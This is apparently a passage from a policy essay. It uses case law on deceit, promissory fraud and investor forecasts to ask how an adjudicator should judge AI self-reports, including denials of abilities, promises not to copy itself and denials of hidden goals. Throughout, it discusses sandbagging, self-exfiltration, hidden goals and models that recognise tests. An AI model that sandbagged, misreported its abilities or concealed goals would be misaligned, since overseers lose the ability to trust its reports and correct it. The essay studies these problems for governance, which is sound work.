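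Statement C, "I have no goal beyond this task", is a similar claim about a present purpose. The judges could assume that company directors have purposes, but an adjudicator judging a language model needs a definition of a goal, such as Thormann's, before C can count as a false statement of fact.

The judges also differed over what the directors knew. Lord Justice Fry thought they knew the statement was false, while Bowen said only that they had been reckless, meaning they did not care whether it was true. Either was enough for deceit, because Bowen considered it dishonest to make a reckless statement in order to influence someone. A model that produces "As an AI, I cannot do that" out of habit may have no regard for the truth, but it isn't trying to influence anyone, so by Bowen's standard this isn't deceit. Recklessness might better describe the developer, if it trained the model to use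 the phrase without checking whether it was true.

### Broken promises

American courts apply the same idea to promises. Someone who makes a promise normally implies that she intends to keep it, so if she has no such intention, she has misstated a fact about herself. Lawyers call this promissory fraud. According to Daily Journal's *The promise is the lie*, a broken promise is fraud only if the speaker had no intention of keeping it when she made it.

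In *Tenzer v. Superscope, Inc.* (1985), Michael Tenzer said that a company's president had promised him 10% of the price if he found a buyer for its headquarters. He found one, but the company never paid him. The Supreme Court of California let his fraud claim go ahead, but required "something more than nonperformance" to show that a promise was insincere, rejecting earlier Californian decisions that suggested breaking it was enough. Texas courts have the same rule, as quoted in *Manziel v. Williams*.

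In *Commonwealth v. True* (1983), a builder took a $3,000 deposit on an unfinished house, missed the completion date and lost the property to a creditor. A trial judge convicted him of larceny, but the Appeals Court of Massachusetts reversed the conviction because nothing showed that he had expected to break the agreement when he took the deposit. Nobody had proved that he was insolvent, and he had done some of the work. The court also quoted the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, which says that someone who fails to keep a promise does not have to prove that the reasons arose after they made it.

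Suppose a model says B, "I would not copy myself", and copies itself a week later. A court following these cases would therefore want evidence besides the copying that the model was insincere when it said B.

In *New Rules for Promissory Fraud* (2006), the law professors Ayres and Klass point out that a sincere promisor can still mislead people about her chances of keeping her promise. They propose changing this law so that courts assume a promise implies at least a 50% chance of performance, unless the context suggests otherwise. They would also have courts recognise a non-fraudulent kind of misrepresentation, for promisors who are honestly wrong about their chances.

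A 50% threshold would be far too lenient for B, since a model could then copy itself in almost half of its opportunities. But the category of non-fraudulent misrepresentation is useful because it lets an adjudicator act on a false forecast without calling it a lie. It may be more useful for AI systems than for people. Ayres and Klass accept the usual assumption that a promisor can't be mistaken about her own intention, but a model might pursue a goal without representing that it does.

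### Opinions and forecasts

The pharmacy company Omnicare told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares also sued. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A chief executive who says "our TVs have the highest resolution available" when a competitor has a better one has misstated a fact, but she has not if she says "I believe" they have the highest resolution and does believe it.

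An opinion can still create liability in three ways. The speaker may not hold it, may support it with a false fact, or may leave out something important about its basis. For example, a company that says "we believe our conduct is lawful" could mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer.

The last of these is especially helpful for A, because an adjudicator can often check the basis of an opinion without knowing whether the model holds it. Suppose a model says "I believe I can't solve these problems". The adjudicator may find from the log that the model never tried, or that it solved a similar problem an hour earlier. Either fact would make the statement misleading to an evaluator who assumed the statement rested on a fair attempt. Evaluators could therefore ask models to give their evidence whenever they deny having an ability.

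The court also said that a speaker who disbelieves her own opinion would not be liable if the opinion happened to be true. By the same reasoning, a model that wrongly thinks it has a secret goal, and denies having one, would not breach a rule against false self-reports.

Congress gave companies more protection for predictions in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Its safe harbour generally protects a company from private lawsuits over a forward-looking statement, such as a profit forecast, if the company labels it as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. The company also escapes liability if the investor can't prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. Either condition is enough, so several appeals courts have concluded that good warnings protect even a forecast the speaker didn't believe.

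There is a good reason to protect forecasts like B in a similar way. If every wrong forecast counted against a developer, the developer could train its models not to make any. But a developer can easily train a model to add "I may be wrong" to every answer. A safe harbour for AI systems should therefore require a testable forecast, with a stated situation and rate, rather than just a caveat. It should not protect a model when there is good evidence that the model believed otherwise.

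### What courts use to infer intent

Ayres and Klass list several kinds of circumstantial evidence that someone never meant to keep a promise, and the Supreme Court of California gives similar examples. Most of these kinds of evidence have some counterpart in an AI system.

| Evidence in court | Counterpart in an AI system | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Motive to deceive | Instructions or training that make the false answer pay | The model may react to words about the stakes by reflex |
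| A breach soon after the promise, with nothing changed | The model copies itself a few steps after saying it would not | Random sampling can change what it does without any plan |
| No preparation to perform, or preparation to do the opposite | A script for copying itself, written before the denial | Most chat models leave no such traces |
| Knowing that the promise could not be kept | A logged success before "I cannot" | The model may have misread the result |
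| Similar broken promises | The same false statement in many runs | The runs may all repeat one stock phrase |
| Assurances that continue after the truth is clear | Repeating "I cannot" after seeing its own solution | A stock phrase can also survive such evidence |

An evaluator has a major advantage over a court because she can run a model again with a different motive and see whether its answer changes. Nobody could rerun the directors' board meeting with the company free of debt.

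Repetition is weaker evidence of insincerity in a model than in a person. Someone who has broken nine similar promises usually remembers them, so it is harder to believe she means the tenth. A model usually starts each conversation with no memory of the others, so a thousand identical false denials may show how often it makes them but reveal little about why.

Motive can also count in the speaker's favour. Ayres and Klass think that if a promisor believed it was in her interest to perform, she very probably intended to. They also warn that an act can be ambiguous evidence of intent, since a promisor may perform part of a contract because she means to finish it or because she wants to delay a lawsuit. Similarly, a model may admit to small faults because it is honest or because it is trying to earn trust.

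### Leaving out statements that nobody can check

An adjudicator could exclude a self-report from the breach test if nobody can establish the facts behind it. Developers would know in advance which statements count, and no system would be found in breach because of a guess. The adjudicator could concentrate on cases like the coding agent's claim to have run its tests, which can be checked against a log.

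The main objection to this rule is that it would exempt much of what the Beijing clause is about. It would also make lying safest where it is hardest to detect. Ayres and Klass suggest setting punitive damages at the wrongdoer's gain divided by the probability of enforcement, so that a liar with a one-in-ten chance of being punished would pay ten times what the lie gained. No penalty would be large enough to deter lying if the rule reduced that probability to zero.

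A milder version would exclude only statements that can't be checked even in principle, and require models to put the rest in testable form. The test would then still cover a claim such as "fewer than one run in 300". Developers might still prefer models that give vague answers, so evaluators would have to treat a refusal to be specific as a failure to answer.

### Requiring proof of a contrary belief

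Under another rule, a statement would be a breach only if someone proves that the system believed it was false. This is close to the law of deceit, and it protects models that make honest errors. It can already work in some cases, such as when an agent receives an error message saying that a file does not exist and then claims to have downloaded it.

But the evidence of belief is often too unreliable to support a verdict, and the rule favours the most skilful liars. Thormann notes that skilled deception may look exactly like honesty from the outside. An adjudicator would then have to rely on the model's internal activity, and there is no agreement on when a pattern there counts as a belief. Thormann discusses four conditions proposed by Herrmann and Levinstein: the pattern should be accurate on subjects the model knows well, avoid contradictions, take a similar form across subjects, and affect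 the model's output. It seems an adjudicator should require at least the last of these. If researchers can change the pattern without changing any of the model's answers, it is poor evidence of what the model believed when it gave them.

The standard of proof could depend on the consequences of a finding. American civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not. For the crime of making a false promise, Ayres and Klass would require evidence that excludes every other explanation "to a moral certainty". An adjudicator could order another audit on moderate evidence of a contrary belief, but require much stronger evidence before banning a model.

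### Keeping the ruling open

The adjudicator could also record the self-report and wait until elicitation or later conduct shows whether it was true. Better elicitation methods may show next year that a self-report made today was false, and nobody would have to pretend to be certain in the meantime.

This only works if the developer keeps the version of the model that made the statement. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2025) reports on a closed-door discussion among 76 experts in London, where participants raised the idea of cryptographic commitments, in which a developer makes a tamper-proof record of its claims about a system's capabilities and constraints before releasing the system. The record could include a code calculated from the model's files, so that an auditor could later confirm she was testing the same version.

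English contract law partly answers the problem of updates. In a 1936 case, a doctor selling his practice truthfully said that it took in £2,000 a year. He then fell ill and its takings dropped to £5 a week, but he did not tell the buyer before they signed the contract. The court held that the buyer could cancel. Developers could have a similar duty to correct or withdraw a model's earlier self-reports when an update makes them unreliable.

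The objection to waiting is that the model may do harm before the ruling comes, and for some statements it will never come. B may concern an opportunity that never arises, and no particular event is likely to settle C. Leaving the ruling open without a deadline has the same effect as excluding the statement. Even when the later conduct can be observed, it has the weakness that courts found in broken promises, since it may show that the forecast was wrong without showing that it was insincere.

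### Presuming misreporting when a denied ability turns up

Under a stricter rule, if a model says "I cannot" and elicitation then recovers the ability, the adjudicator would presume that the model misreported its ability unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer can best explain the result because it has the model's earlier versions, its training records and the means to run further tests. The rule would also give developers a reason to look hard for hidden abilities before anyone else does.

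Courts rejected a similar inference for broken promises, and the inference is risky here because training can teach an ability as well as reveal one. In the earlier invented case of 2,000 denials, scores rose for 475 models, and 380 of those had told the truth. Suppose the developers' explanations rebut the presumption for 90% of the truthful models and, wrongly, for 10% of the others. The presumption would still apply to 38 truthful models and about 86 that made a false claim, so nearly a third of the findings would be wrong. Some of the 86 false claims would be honest errors.

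The Beijing clause treats designers as possible victims of deception, but under this rule the developer would also be defending the system that may have deceived it. A developer that faces a penalty has a reason to explain the evidence away.

The adjudicator could avoid some of these problems by presuming only that the denial was false, and requiring separate evidence before calling it strategic. She should presume this only after controlling for teaching, for example by giving a benign model the same demonstrations.

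### Giving self-reports no weight as evidence of safety

The remaining rule concerns what a developer may rely on to claim that a system is safe. The Beijing statement puts the burden of proof on developers, and IDAIS suggests in the section on measurement and evaluation that they meet it with "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". A model's own assurance is none of these. The statement also calls for methods of applying the red lines before there is a meaningful risk of crossing them, and for investment in red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

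If denials don't count as evidence, false ones bring a model little benefit. The tort of deceit requires that someone relied on the false statement, and under this rule nobody would rely on A, B or C when deciding whether to release the model. There are precedents for making companies prove safety first. Participants in the London discussion wanted rules for AI products used by children to be about as strict as those for medicines, with companies having to show safety before entering the market.

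A developer would find "this system can't consistently mislead its overseers" as hard to prove as an evaluator would find statement A. A regulator could settle for an agreed list of tests, but some misleading systems would go undetected. The Future Society's report also raises the concern that systems may improve too quickly for developers to prepare thorough safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use). If no developer can meet the burden of proof, the rule in effect bans harmless systems along with dangerous ones.

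Ignoring self-reports would also discard useful warnings, so it would be better to give denials no weight but investigate admissions. Courts make a similar distinction when they admit some second-hand statements because the statements went against the speaker's interest.

### The three statements under each rule

In the table, "cleared" means a misleading system is not found in breach, and "condemned" means a system is found in breach although it did not strategically misreport. The last row is different because its rule produces no finding about the statement.

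| Rule | A: "I cannot solve these problems" | B: "I would not copy myself" | C: "I have no goal beyond this task" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude uncheckable statements | **Cleared:** a model hiding the skill. **Condemned:** nobody | **Cleared:** a model that plans to copy itself. **Condemned:** nobody | **Cleared:** a model that knows its hidden goal. **Condemned:** nobody |
| Require proof of contrary belief | **Cleared:** a model that hides the skill without writing down its reasons. **Condemned:** a model whose reasoning the adjudicator misreads | **Cleared:** a model with an unwritten plan. **Condemned:** a model playing an escaping AI in a story | **Cleared:** a model whose goal no detector finds. **Condemned:** a sincere model that a detector wrongly flags |
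| Keep the ruling open | **Cleared:** a model that resists elicitation. **Condemned:** a model that learned the skill later or did not know it had it | **Cleared:** a model that never gets the chance or recognises every test. **Condemned:** a model that was sincere but forecast badly | **Cleared:** almost any model with a hidden goal. **Condemned:** a model with an odd habit that looks like a goal |
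| Presume misreporting when the ability turns up | **Cleared:** a model that resists elicitation, or whose developer explains the result away. **Condemned:** a truthful or mistaken model whose developer can't explain it | Does not apply, so a misleading model goes free | Does not apply, so a misleading model goes free |
| Give self-reports no weight | The lie gains nothing, but a dangerous model gets through if the developer's other tests miss the skill. A harmless one may stay unreleased | The same, if tests miss the copying | The same, if tests miss the goal |

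Exclusion never leads to a wrong finding of breach because it never leads to any finding of breach for these statements. The presumption is the most aggressive rule for A but is useless for the other two. None of the first four rules works well for C.

### Combining the rules

These rules conflict much less if regulators decide whether a system can be released separately from whether it deceived someone. For release, they can give the system's denials no weight and ask for other evidence. A wrong verdict about its honesty then matters less, because nobody was relying on that honesty to keep people safe. For a finding of deception, they can require evidence that the system believed otherwise, since the finding is partly about why it made the statement.

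The other rules can support these two. Suppose a model says A, and one demonstration then raises its score on new hacking exercises by 40 points, while a benign model given the same demonstration gains 5. The developer should add safeguards immediately, whatever the explanation. The adjudicator would presume that A was false and give the developer a fixed time, perhaps 60 days, to show that the training taught the skill. If the developer couldn't show this, she would record a false self-report. She would find strategic misreporting only if there were further evidence, such as an earlier success in the log and more frequent denials when a high score would delay release. Otherwise she would leave that question open and require the developer to preserve the model.

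B would go through the same process, except that testers would measure a rate instead of recovering an ability. If the model forecast copying in fewer than one in 300 runs and tests find it in one in 20, the forecast was wrong, and the developer has to deal with the higher rate. This would count as deception only with evidence that the model expected the higher rate. For C, the test would rarely produce a finding, so the release decision would have to rest on safeguards that work even if the model has a further goal.

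This combination still clears strategic systems of deception if they leave no evidence of their beliefs. I think that is acceptable for the verdict on deception, but only if the release decision ignores the system's denial. A regulator who was privately reassured by "I would never do that" when deciding on release would bring back the problem that separating the two decisions was meant to solve.

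### One statement or a pattern

The law of deceit usually examines one statement at one moment. In *Edgington*, the investor complained of three misstatements in one prospectus. Bowen rejected two because nobody had proved dishonesty, but the third was enough to win the case. The Beijing clause instead covers systems that can "consistently" cause misunderstanding, which suggests judging a pattern of statements.

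Requiring a pattern of flagged statements also protects honest systems from unreliable tests. Suppose a test for lying wrongly flags 5% of honest statements. If a model makes 200 honest statements, the test will almost certainly flag at least one. If the adjudicator requires 20 flags before finding a breach, the chance of wrongly finding one falls to about 0.3%. If a model instead lies in a fifth of its 200 statements and the test catches 60% of lies, the test would flag about 32 statements on average, and the adjudicator would find a breach about 99% of the time. These figures assume that the test's errors are independent, so 200 repetitions of one stock phrase should count as closer to a single statement.

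The direction of the errors can also be informative. If a model makes 20 errors about its abilities, and honest errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that 18 or more are underestimates is about 1 in 5,000. That result would be strong evidence of a bias, although training to refuse requests could produce the same bias without any intent to mislead. The adjudicator would still want to know whether the bias grows when the model has something to gain.

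She also has to decide which answers to count together when looking for a pattern. A model might answer 98% of questions about itself accurately but give a false answer every time someone asks about hacking, the subject that matters to the regulator. Its overall rate of misleading answers would then be only 2%. Counting separately for each red line fits the purpose of the clause much better, because the clause is about misunderstandings of particular dangers.

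The words "able to" also mean that a system could breach the clause before it had misled anyone. OpenAI's experiment in which Astra sandbagged on instruction would then be relevant evidence. An adjudicator could run such a test without deciding what the model believes or wants. But under this reading, any capable system that lies well when instructed to might be in breach. Such a result seems more suitable as a reason to improve monitoring before release than as proof of a breach.

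Judging only patterns has a serious drawback, because one false denial just before release could do more damage than a hundred false statements about trivial abilities. A model that lied only then would never show a pattern. Its developer would need safeguards that don't depend on the denial, and the adjudicator should be able to act on a single statement when there is strong evidence that the model believed otherwise.
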